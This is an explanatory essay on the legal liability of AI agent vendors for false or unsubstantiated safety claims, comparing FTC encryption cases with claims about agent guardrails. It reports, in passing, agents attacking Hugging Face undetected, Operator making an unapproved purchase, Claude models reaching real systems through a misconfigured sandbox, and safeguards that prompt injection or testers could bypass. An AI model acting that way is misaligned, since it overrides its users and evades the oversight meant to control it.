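# Legal liability for overstated safety features in AI agent products

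## AI agents, guardrails and the promises made about them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. Companies that sell agents also tell buyers what keeps the agents safe, for example that the software asks before it spends money, that filters block dangerous content, or that staff watch for trouble. If such a statement is false or the safeguard fails, the company can be liable, meaning that a court can order it to pay or to change what it does. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, after agents under test attacked the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards and misled the public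 about its safety practices.

### What an agent is, and who stands behind it

Most agents run on a language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which plan and act towards a goal. The difference matters for liability because an agent can cause harm directly, while a chatbot usually causes harm through a person who acts on its answer.

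Definitions of an AI agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, sets four conditions. The system must work with minimal oversight, pursue a high-level goal, be able to change things in its surroundings as well as talk about them, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. In practice, pursuing a high-level goal meant using a tool at least three times without step-by-step instructions. Litigants use looser wording. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits suing AI developers borrow OpenAI's description of systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The looser definition is probably enough for liability, since the dispute will be over what the software did and what its maker had promised.

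Several parties can be involved when an AI agent causes harm. The model developer trains the underlying model. The vendor builds or sells the agent. The deployer is the business that puts the agent to work, and is usually the vendor's customer. The user gives the agent a task. A third party is someone harmed by the agent who neither bought nor used it. One company can hold more than one role. OpenAI, for example, both trained the model behind Operator, its first agent, and sold Operator to the public.

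More often, different companies supply the model, build the agent and deploy it. HubSpot, a business-software company, sells agents called Breeze that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot's customers set up each agent by filling in templates and choose whether its actions need approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product, in which HubSpot cannot foresee every use and its customer cannot inspect the model. When an unapproved action goes through, the cause may be a model that failed to follow an instruction, a faulty check in the vendor's software, or a customer who switched the check off. The vendor's advertisement covers all three causes, though the vendor controls only its own software.

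### What guardrails do

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop an agent from doing harm. Vendors usually combine several. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, for example, lists refusals of high-risk tasks, confirmation prompts before critical actions, and active monitoring.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but training does not guarantee a refusal, and a cleverly worded request may get through. Filters are separate software that checks text on its way in and out. For example, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, compares both the user's input and the model's response with policies that the customer sets. Permission limits restrict what an agent can access, so an agent without access to a bank account cannot move money out of it. Isolation, or sandboxing, restricts access more broadly by running the agent in a closed computer system with little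 or no route to the internet. Approval steps halt the agent until a person agrees. Monitoring records what the agent does and raises alerts, which help only if someone receives them in time to act.

An approval step can take two forms. In one, the developer trains the model to recognise an important action and ask first, so the safeguard is only as dependable as the model's judgment. In the other, ordinary software outside the model blocks the payment until an approval is recorded. An IMF note on payments by agents makes a similar distinction between forming the intention to pay, authorising the payment and settling it, and partly aims to show where rule-based safeguards remain essential. A buyer who reads "the agent asks before it pays" cannot tell which form the vendor has built.

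Public documents often don't show what guardrails an agent product has. Of the 30 products in the Index, nine had documented isolation and eight had documented limits on permissions or tools. Three, all tools for programmers, asked the user before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Nine products had no documented guardrails at all, and 25 disclosed no internal safety results. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, generally offered guardrails as modules that customers could choose to add. Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the products, so an undocumented guardrail may still exist. Their counts measure what vendors put in writing, which is a large part of what matters for liability.

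### Four kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a vendor's statement that a guardrail exists, works, or works to a stated degree. Such claims can be absolute, statistical, procedural or aspirational, and these four kinds differ in what it takes to prove them false.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced a web browser, since retired, with a built-in agent. OpenAI wrote that the agent "cannot run code in the browser, download files, or install extensions". This claim is absolute, so a single downloaded file would make it false. It may still have been safe to make, because it describes a permission limit, and engineers can check whether the agent has any means of downloading files. "Cannot" is much riskier when it describes something the model has merely learned not to do. OpenAI was more careful about attacks through instructions hidden in web pages, conceding in the same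 announcement that the safeguards "will not stop every attack".

Statistical claims give a rate. In June 2026 AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertised a check on model outputs with "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses". To show that this is false, a critic has to know which responses AWS tested, on which subjects and against which written policy. "Up to" makes this harder, because a single test at 99% would make the claim literally true. The figure also doesn't show how many incorrect responses the check misses. AWS also promised "provable assurance through mathematical guarantees", which is hard to reconcile with a 99% figure and brings the statement closer to an absolute claim. Any published rate applies only to the test that produced it, including the 1% attack success rate that Anthropic reported for a browser agent while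 warning of "meaningful risk", and the zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios reported for a later model in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

In a procedural claim, the vendor promises that a certain step takes place, such as approval by a person, logging, or staff monitoring of every test. When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, it wrote, in a passage quoted by Futurism, that the agent "should ask for approval" before any significant action such as submitting an order. Weeks later, Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He had logged it in to a grocery service that held a saved credit card, and then walked away from the computer. Operator bought the eggs, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* puts the bill at $31.43. OpenAI told Fowler, whose column the NZ Herald reprinted,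 that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

A procedural claim becomes false as soon as the agent skips the step, even if no one loses money, and the company's own logs may be enough to prove it. OpenAI's use of "should" complicates this case a little, because it can mean either that Operator will ask or only that OpenAI designed it to ask. A shopper would probably take it to mean that Operator will ask.

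Aspirational claims describe an attitude or a priority. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press after the state sued, "We take misalignment seriously". Misalignment here means AI behaviour that departs from what the company instructed or intended. Evidence about the company itself could refute such a claim, for example internal messages showing that managers knew of a danger and shipped anyway, but a failure rate could not. "We prioritized safety", from the announcement of Atlas, is a borderline case because it is partly a statement about the past, which makes it a little easier to check against budgets and schedules.

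### A false claim and an inadequate safeguard

A vendor can do wrong by making an untrue claim about a safeguard or by having an inadequate one. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of both, alleging that the company "misled and endangered the public". The two often occur together. A letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) on behalf of several states says that the "secure and isolated" environment in which OpenAI tested its agents was neither secure nor isolated. If OpenAI described the environment to the public in those words, the description was untrue and the isolation was inadequate.

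A weak guardrail and a false claim about guardrails can each occur without the other. OpenAI had monitoring systems during the Hugging Face attack. They failed to alert the researchers running the test, and the company learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The statement "we monitor our tests" would still have been true. A vendor that has no guardrails and says nothing about them also makes no false claim. Conversely, a vendor might advertise human review of every payment but use a program that catches more errors than a person would. The advertisement would be false even though customers were better protected than they thought.

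False claims and inadequate safeguards also need different fixes. A vendor can correct a false claim by rewriting a web page, but fixing an inadequate safeguard takes engineering. If the law punishes only false claims, the cheapest response may be to reword the claim and leave the safeguard as it is.

In a hypothetical example, a vendor sells a payment agent to 2,000 business customers at $12,000 a year each, for revenue of $24 million. Each customer's agent makes 500 payments a year, a million in all. The vendor advertises that no payment leaves without approval, but the approval check fails once in 10,000 payments, so 100 unapproved payments go out each year. Each one costs a different customer $30,000, for a total loss of $3 million. The vendor could add a separate approval gate outside the model for $1.2 million a year. The gate would stop 90 of the 100 payments and prevent $2.7 million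 of the loss.

Each customer has a one-in-twenty chance per year of a misdirected payment, which would cost it two and a half years of fees. The gate would cost $600 per customer, or 5% of the fee. The vendor loses nothing directly when a payment is misdirected, so the gate would only add to its expenses unless customers leave or the law makes the vendor pay some of the $3 million in losses.

The advertisement makes an absolute claim, which is false 100 times a year and would still be false ten times a year with the gate. If the vendor instead wrote "99.99% of payments wait for approval", the claim would be true today without the gate, but customers would still lose $3 million. A real vendor would not know its failure rate this exactly, and finding it out would also cost money.

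### Who can use which legal route

The legal routes available depend on who is complaining and about what. Deception law covers false claims and is enforced mainly by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and wants $2,500 per violation from each OpenAI defendant, plus restitution and any profits from the violations. The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI under that state's deceptive-practices statute, and the four nonprofits are seeking court orders against five developers under the UCL. Statutory duties are also enforced mainly by public authorities. California's SB 53, as Fortune (2026) explains, requires major AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks and bars misleading statements about compliance. Customers and third parties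 can sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, if the vendor owed them that care. Strict product liability requires no proof of carelessness, and Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that anyone harmed by a defective product can claim against any party in the supply chain. They add that software is part product and part service, and that harm from services is usually treated as negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo, in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, doubts that US courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, while a new EU directive, due in December 2026, makes claims over defective software easier. Customers who signed a contract can sue under it, on the terms the vendor wrote. They can also sue over misrepresentation, as a California business owner did over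 ChatGPT's legal advice in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026). Plaintiffs can combine these routes, and the complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) pleads strict product liability, negligence and a UCL violation.

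## How consumer law punished false encryption claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, pursued companies over false security claims years before AI agents went on sale. Several of its cases concern encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. As with an agent's guardrails, customers pay for encryption but can't easily check that they are getting it. In 2020 the FTC accused the videoconferencing company Zoom of misdescribing its encryption for years, and Zoom settled without paying the agency anything.

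### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC (1983) set out its working definition of deception in a policy letter to Congress, with two commissioners dissenting. A company deceives if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The statement, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. According to the advertisers' association ANA (2025), a federal appeals court approved this definition in 1992, and the FTC does not have to prove that anyone was injured.

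A misleading claim can be express or implied. An express claim is stated outright. To find an implied claim, the FTC looks at the net impression of the whole advertisement, sometimes using surveys or expert witnesses. Listerine's label once put the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a mention of colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the two phrases together implied that the mouthwash cured colds, though the label never said so. Omitting information can also be misleading if people needed it to avoid being misled by a statement or a reasonable expectation, but a seller does not have to disclose everything a buyer would like to know.

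The reasonable-consumer standard protects sellers from liability for silly readings, such as the FTC's example of a person who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most buyers don't share it, and misleading a significant minority is enough for liability. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Small print may not correct a false headline, since many people read only the headline.

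When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC judges it from the position of a reasonable member of that group. It would read a drug advertisement for doctors, for example, with a doctor's knowledge in mind. For technical products, this standard can favor either side, because a security engineer may see through an encryption claim that a dentist would believe.

Materiality is usually easy to show for a safety claim. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that a business would not pay to advertise something its customers didn't care about. It presumes the same of claims that significantly involve health or safety. The company can rebut these presumptions with evidence. The FTC does not have to prove the company's state of mind, so an honest mistake can be deceptive. But if the evidence shows that a seller meant to imply a claim, the FTC infers that the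 claim was material.

The FTC generally leaves alone puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. Whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on context. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The FTC rejected the defence because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable. The FTC can also act against an opinion if the speaker doesn't hold it or if listeners reasonably take it for a statement of fact. It generally treats expert opinion as fact, so a company probably has less room to defend praise from its own security specialists as mere opinion.

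### Evidence before the claim, and the separate test for unfairness

A true claim can still break the law if the company had no good reason to believe it. In its policy statement on substantiation, attached to a 1984 decision, the FTC explained that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it, so making the claim without that basis is deceptive. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. If the advertisement doesn't indicate how much evidence supports the claim, the FTC decides how much is required by considering the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect.

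For a security product, these factors conflict. A false claim can do serious damage, which raises the standard, but testing against every possible attack is expensive or impossible, which lowers it. Whatever the standard, the company must have its evidence before it publishes the claim. Evidence gathered later may persuade the FTC not to sue, or to ask for a narrower order, but it does not excuse the company. If the vendor of payment agents in the earlier example had advertised, without measuring anything, that 99.99% of payments wait for approval, it would have lacked a reasonable basis even if later tests produced exactly that number.

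Unfairness is a separate violation that requires no false statement, so the FTC can bring an unfairness case against a company that said nothing about safety. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. An unfairness case is usually more work than a deception case, because the FTC has to show actual or likely harm and weigh it against the practice's benefits. In a deception case, it can compare the company's words with its product.

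### What Zoom promised and what it built

Zoom had about 600,000 paying customers in July 2019, and 88% of them were businesses with ten or fewer employees. The pandemic then raised its daily meeting participants from about 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. People used Zoom for therapy sessions, medical appointments and Alcoholics Anonymous meetings, according to the FTC's *Complaint*.

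Zoom's main claim was that it offered end-to-end encryption. Suppose a doctor and a patient talk by video through the provider's servers. With ordinary encryption, the provider may hold a key that lets it unscramble the call, even if it has promised never to. With end-to-end encryption, only the doctor's and the patient's devices have the keys, so the provider has no readable copy that a hacker, a dishonest employee or a government could obtain.

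From at least June 2016, Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption on its website, in its security guides and in answers to customers who asked. Users who hovered over a green padlock during a meeting saw the message "Zoom is using an end to end encrypted connection". A January 2019 Zoom white paper correctly defined the term to mean that only participants with the key could decrypt a session. But Zoom's own servers, some of them in China, held keys that would have allowed Zoom to access all meetings except those hosted through Connecter, a product that ran on the customer's own servers. The FTC did not allege that Zoom had listened to anyone's calls, and it did not need to, because Zoom's ability to access them made its encryption claim false.

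Zoom also advertised encryption with 256-bit keys but used 128-bit keys. A 256-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> times as many possible values as a 128-bit key. The US National Security Agency accepts the longer key for top-secret material and the shorter one only for material classed as secret. But no present computer could find a 128-bit key by trying every possibility, so the shorter key alone probably put few customers at risk. Zoom's mode of encryption, electronic code book, may have been a worse weakness. It turns identical blocks of data into identical scrambled blocks, so patterns in the original can show through. The FTC mentioned the mode but based its charge on the key length, for which Zoom had published a false figure.

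In its third false claim, Zoom told paying customers that it put recorded meetings in secure, encrypted storage once the meeting had ended. According to the FTC, Zoom kept the recordings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days before moving them there.

The last part of the case concerned ZoomOpener, a local web server that Zoom secretly installed on Mac users' computers through an update in July 2018. Apple had changed its Safari browser so that a link could not open another application until the user agreed in a dialogue box, which added a click before each Zoom meeting. ZoomOpener bypassed the box, so clicking on a meeting link put the user straight into the meeting, with the camera on unless the user had changed the default. An attacker could have hidden a meeting inside an ordinary-looking web page and watched whoever followed the link.

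The ZoomOpener program stayed on the computer after the user deleted Zoom, and could reinstall Zoom without the user's permission. It also had security holes. Zoom's release notes described the update that installed it as "Minor bug fixes". The program reached more than 3.8 million US consumers before a security researcher exposed it in July 2019. Zoom then issued a patch, and a day later Apple removed the program from users' machines.

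### How the FTC framed the charges

The FTC brought five counts against Zoom. Three alleged false statements about end-to-end encryption, key length and recordings. The fourth alleged that installing ZoomOpener was an unfair practice. Mac users could not reasonably have avoided the harm because they did not know the program was there, and the FTC saw no benefit large enough to justify removing Apple's protection without replacing it. The fifth alleged that the release notes were deceptive by omission. "Minor bug fixes" might have been accurate, but it left out what a user would have wanted to know before installing the update.

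The FTC could use Zoom's own marketing to show that its encryption claims were material. In a January 2017 blog post, Zoom had cited customer feedback that "end-to-end AES 256 bit encryption" was important to businesses and one of the reasons for Zoom's growth, which would have made it hard to argue that customers did not care about encryption.

Zoom had apologised in April 2020. Its chief product officer wrote that the company had never intended to deceive its customers, but conceded that it had not used the term "end-to-end encryption" in its accepted sense. Under the 1983 test this was close to conceding the case, because good intentions are no defence, and neither is a private definition if reasonable customers rely on the ordinary one.

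The FTC quoted Zoom's statements that it took "security seriously" and made privacy and security "the highest priority", but did not charge these aspirational claims as deceptive. It also listed serious weaknesses in Zoom's internal security, including a lack of training in secure software development, no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for remote access to its systems, and software patches that were a year or more late. None of the counts rested on these weaknesses alone. Most of the case was about differences between what Zoom claimed and what it had built, so a competitor that had the same encryption but described it accurately would have avoided the first three counts.

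### A settlement without a payment

Zoom settled through a consent order, the usual end to an FTC case. The agency's staff investigate and draft a complaint, and the company agrees to an order instead of contesting the charges, without having to admit anything. The commissioners vote on the deal, publish it for 30 days of public comment and vote again. A final order has the force of law for the company's future conduct. In 2020, each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $43,280, according to the FTC's announcement of the settlement.

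The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids Zoom from misrepresenting its security features, expressly or by implication, but most of it deals with engineering. Zoom must run a written security programme and review every software update before release, including for any attempt to bypass a browser's or operating system's protections. It must scan its networks for weaknesses at least every quarter and fix the serious ones within 30 days, or record why it has not. Once a year, it must have someone try to break in to test its defences. An outside assessor approved by the FTC must examine the programme every two years and may not rely mainly on what Zoom's managers say. A senior manager must certify compliance each year. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*.

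The requirements are this detailed partly because the FTC lost *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). In that case, a federal appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to maintain reasonable security, because the instruction was too vague to enforce. A list of specific measures is easier to defend in court. Because of that list, a case mostly about false statements ended with 20 years of required security work, which shows that deception law can do more than make companies change their wording.

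The order contains no fine, no refunds and no requirement to tell customers what had happened. The commissioners approved it by three votes to two. In a *Dissenting Statement*, Commissioner Rohit Chopra (2020) objected that the order did not let small businesses leave long contracts they had signed because of false claims, or give them credit towards future service. It also gave honest competitors nothing for the customers they had lost. And because Zoom admitted nothing, customers would find it harder to bring their own lawsuits. Chopra doubted the order would change much, since Zoom had already accepted similar duties in a May 2020 agreement with New York's attorney general. He argued that if the FTC was unsure of its power to get money, it could have joined with states, many of which can seek civil penalties for the same conduct.

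Rebecca Kelly Slaughter (2020), the other dissenter, made a similar point about deterrence in her *Dissenting Statement*. She also objected that the order dealt with security and neglected privacy. In her view, Zoom's basic problem was that it tended to put ease of use ahead of users' privacy, and a security programme would not fix that.

In their *Majority Statement*, Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2020) replied that the order protected hundreds of millions of users immediately, while the extra relief would probably have required long litigation. Many people used Zoom for free or paid monthly, so they had little to recover and could leave at any time. The majority thought a court was unlikely to grant the extra relief on these facts, and that extensive press coverage had made a separate notice to customers unnecessary.

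The majority's argument is reasonable for people who used Zoom for free but weaker for the 600,000 customers who paid. Refunding each of them one month at $14.99, the price of Zoom's cheapest paid plan, would have cost about $9 million, or 1.4% of Zoom's 2019 revenue of $622.7 million. Zoom might well have agreed to that without a long fight.

The FTC received 12 public comments and made the order final on January 19, 2021, again by three votes to two (FTC, 2021). In a second *Dissenting Statement*, Slaughter (2021) objected that most of the comments were critical and that the majority had made no changes. Wilson (2021), who was in the majority, said in a separate statement that she was willing to support orders combining privacy and security in future cases, including first-time ones.

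Zoom fixed the main problem shortly before the settlement became public. PYMNTS's *Zoom Strikes FTC Settlement Over Deceptive Privacy Practices* reports that the company began offering real end-to-end encryption in October 2020, after a 90-day security drive and after dropping its plan to exclude free users. The change followed bad publicity, customer worries and the investigation, and it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

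### What private lawsuits added

Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, which only the FTC enforces. Zoom's users sued under state law and contract instead, and in 2021 Zoom agreed to pay $85 million to settle their class action. Paying subscribers could claim 15% of their subscription fees or $25, whichever was more, and other users could claim up to $15. The suit also covered intruders who disrupted meetings and the sharing of data with companies such as Facebook, so the encryption claims account for only part of the settlement.

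Zoom's shareholders did better: the company agreed to pay $150 million to settle their suit, which alleged that it had misled them by claiming to offer end-to-end encryption (Konnath, *Zoom To Pay Investors $150M In Suit Over Encryption Claims*, 2023). A judge approved the deal in November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Zoom Judge Approves $150 Million Investors Deal, Cuts Legal Fees*, 2025).

The two settlements totaled $235 million, while Zoom paid the FTC nothing. The lack of admissions in the FTC order did not prevent large settlements here, though Chopra's worry that it would hinder private suits was sensible. Zoom was an unusually good target because it had hundreds of millions of users and a share price that investors could point to. A small software company that sells to a few hundred businesses probably wouldn't face either kind of class action.

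### Dental software and web hosting

Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sells software to dental practices, was in some ways a clearer case than Zoom. It advertised that its Dentrix G5 program gave patient records industry-standard encryption and so helped dentists comply with HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health data. According to the FTC, the program used a simpler method of masking data. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Dental Practice Software Provider Settles with FTC Over Deceptive Encryption Claims* (2016) notes that Dentrix's database supplier had told Schein what form of protection the database used. Schein allegedly knew in 2010 that the method was weaker, according to FDAnews' *Software Provider Settles FTC Charges on Data Encryption* (2016).

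Schein paid $250,000 and had to notify the dentists who had bought the software during the period of the false claims. This was more than Zoom had to do for its customers, perhaps partly because there was evidence that Schein knew its claims were false. The database company made the protection, but Schein described it falsely to dentists and had to answer for that description. Many vendors of AI agents are in Schein's position because they advertise the behaviour of a model that another company trained.

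GoDaddy, a web hosting company, made vaguer claims. It advertised "award-winning security", which sounds like puffery, and the FTC also accused it of falsely claiming to use reasonable and appropriate measures against intruders, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GoDaddy and Provides Guidance on Security Practices*. To support this accusation, the FTC said that GoDaddy kept no proper inventory of its equipment and did not manage software updates, use multi-factor authentication or monitor effectively for attacks, as Mondaq's *FTC Action Against GoDaddy Reinforces Urgency of Strong Data Security Practices* explains. Intruders broke in several times between 2019 and 2022. The FTC made its order final in May 2025, and GoDaddy did not have to pay anything.

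Schein's and Zoom's central claims were each about one technical feature, so the FTC could refute them by looking at how the product worked. GoDaddy's claim was general, so the FTC had to argue about what reasonable security requires, which is close to asking whether the company had been careless. A company that promises reasonable protection therefore gives the FTC a way to treat poor engineering as deception, and companies can't escape liability simply by replacing precise claims with vague ones.

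| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Main remedy | Paid to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Schein (2016) | Industry-standard encryption of patient records | A simpler method of masking data | Ban on misleading claims; notice to customers | $250,000 |
| Zoom (2020, final 2021) | End-to-end, 256-bit encryption; recordings stored encrypted after the meeting | Zoom held the keys; 128-bit encryption; recordings unencrypted for up to 60 days | Ban on misleading claims; security programme; outside assessments for 20 years | Nothing |
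| Twitter (2022, second case) | Phone numbers and email addresses collected to secure accounts | Twitter also used them to target advertising | New order with privacy and security duties | $150 million |
| GoDaddy (2025) | "Award-winning security"; reasonable protective measures | Basic security tools missing or badly used | Ban on misleading claims; security programme; outside assessments | Nothing |

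### Why a first violation is cheap and a second is not

Twitter paid so much more than the others because it was already under an FTC order. Section 5 does not itself authorize a fine the first time a company deceives its customers. The FTC needs some other power to get money from a first-time violator, and it lost the most useful one in 2021.

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act allows the agency to sue in federal court to stop a violation (Fair, 2019). For decades, lower courts read this as including the power to make companies give back what they had earned by deception. *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) concerned payday lenders whom a court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) authorizes only injunctions, meaning orders to stop, and does not let the FTC obtain refunds or profits.

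The FTC can still seek money through a slower route, Section 19 of the Act. It must first win a case in its own administrative court, then show a federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC can prove deception against a company that was merely wrong, but to get money this way it must show something closer to bad faith. Zoom could have answered that it had misused a technical term, but Schein would have found that harder to argue if its supplier had told it the truth.

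The Supreme Court decided *AMG* three months after the Zoom order became final, so the decision does not by itself explain that settlement. But the challenge was already under way, and Chopra mentioned in his dissent that Section 13(b) was under considerable scrutiny in the courts. By the time of the GoDaddy case in 2025, the limit was settled law. A company in that position knows that the FTC would need years of litigation to get any money, so it has little reason to offer any in a settlement. The FTC can also write a rule defining a practice as deceptive and seek money from companies that break it, as Chopra recommended for data security, but rulemaking is slow. State attorneys general are less restricted, and California's claim for penalties against OpenAI does not require an earlier order.

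Consent orders partly make up for the FTC's weak position, because a company that pays little in its first case can pay heavily for violating the resulting order. In 2011 Twitter settled charges that it had failed to protect users' private information, after hackers twice gained administrative control of the service. It paid nothing and accepted a 20-year order not to mislead users about privacy or security. From 2013 to 2019 it asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and more than 140 million users provided them. Twitter also used this information to target advertisements. In 2022 it paid a $150 million civil penalty for violating the 2011 order.

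Twitter's penalty was much larger than the $250,000 that Schein paid, but it came to a little over $1 per user and about 3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.1 billion. The maximum penalties are far higher. If Zoom repeated its claims and a court counted each of 600,000 paying customers as a separate violation, the 2020 maximum of $43,280 per violation would give a total of about $26 billion. No court is likely to order that much, and the maximum mainly gives the FTC leverage in negotiations.

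A consent order also binds only the company that agreed to it. The FTC Act allows penalties against other companies that knowingly do what the agency has already found deceptive, but only if the finding came in a contested case, and the Act expressly excludes consent orders. Zoom's order therefore does not expose other companies to fines, and the FTC would have to treat a competitor's use of the same false claim about encryption as a first violation.

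## When a claim about an AI guardrail is deceptive

The FTC could test Zoom's main encryption claim by finding out who held the keys, and the answer stayed the same until Zoom changed its software. Claims about AI guardrails are harder to judge. A guardrail's success rate depends on the kind of input, the model version and the configuration, and the people trying to get past it adapt when it improves.

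The configuration alone can decide whether a claim is true. The AI developer Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. "The model refuses to help with hacking" could be true of Fable and false of Mythos. Mistakes in the set-up matter too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

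An advertisement written for one version of a product can become false when the vendor, or the company that supplies its model, releases an update, because the new version can be safer in some areas and less safe in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes how the company tested the model, reports that in longer conversations the model's safety performance improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

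According to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Even this large improvement would not justify advertising that a model "cannot be tricked".

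### The four kinds of claim

In the earlier example, the vendor claims that no payment goes out without approval, but 100 of the payment agent's million payments a year do. The claim is express, so the FTC would presume that it was material, and a small-business owner would reasonably take it literally. The vendor would have a weak defence in arguing that everyone knows software sometimes fails, because customers want an approval step to catch failures in the rest of the software.

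The FTC could also challenge the claim before the agent made any unapproved payment. If the vendor relied only on training the model to ask first, it had no reasonable basis for promising that the model always would. An approval gate outside the model would give the vendor better evidence, because engineers can inspect the gate's code. But the gate in the example still misses ten payments a year, so the vendor would need to describe what the gate does and drop the word "no".

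The claim "99.99% of payments wait for approval" could mislead customers even though it is true on average. Suppose 10,000 of the million payments go to someone the customer has never paid before, and all 100 failures are among those. The failure rate is then 1% for new payees and zero for everyone else. A customer who buys an approval step is probably thinking of new payees, since fraud and mistakes are most likely there. If the vendor knew about the pattern and advertised only the average, the FTC could treat the omission as deceptive.

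The procedural claim "a person approves every payment" is harder to judge if the customer's employee approves 300 requests a day without reading them. The claim is still literally true, and the customer's inattention is not the vendor's fault. But if the approval screen shows the amount and hides the payee, the vendor has advertised a check that no one could carry out properly. Monitoring claims raise the same problem, because monitors can run without raising the alarm, as OpenAI's did during the attack on Hugging Face. Buyers care about monitoring mainly because it might catch something, so "we monitor every payment" probably implies that someone would notice a bad payment in time to act.

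An aspirational claim such as "your security is our highest priority" is the hardest to challenge as deceptive, and the FTC did not charge Zoom over a similar line. But if the vendor's managers rejected the $1.2 million gate as too expensive while telling customers that safety came before cost, their emails could show that they did not mean the claim. Vague words can also imply something specific, and even a product name can suggest that nobody needs to supervise the product, as critics of Tesla's Autopilot marketing argued.

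### AI claims the FTC has challenged

The FTC has not yet had to settle the difficult questions, because the AI claims it has challenged were further from the truth. In the simplest case, Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms offered small businesses a service called Active Listening, which did not exist as sold. They said that it used AI to detect when people talking near phones, televisions and smart speakers intended to buy something, and then aimed advertisements at those people within a chosen area. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* explains that the companies instead bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a markup. They also falsely claimed that consumers had opted in, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms* (2026).

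The FTC (2026) announced the settlements in May and made them final on August 26. MyChesCo's *FTC Finalizes $930,000 Settlement Over ‘Active Listening’ Claims* reports that Cox must pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, and that the $930,000 total will go to Cox's customers. Those customers were businesses, as most buyers of AI agents are. The FTC got money for what was apparently a first violation. One likely reason is that selling an email list as a listening system looks dishonest enough to meet the test for refunds under Section 19. A vendor that advertised an approval step it had never built would be in a similar position.

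Evolv Technologies had a real product, a walk-through weapons scanner. It advertised that the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops, and cut staffing costs by 70%. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, the FTC found that the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing, and had set off many false alarms. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, described the main count as covering claims that were both false and unsubstantiated.

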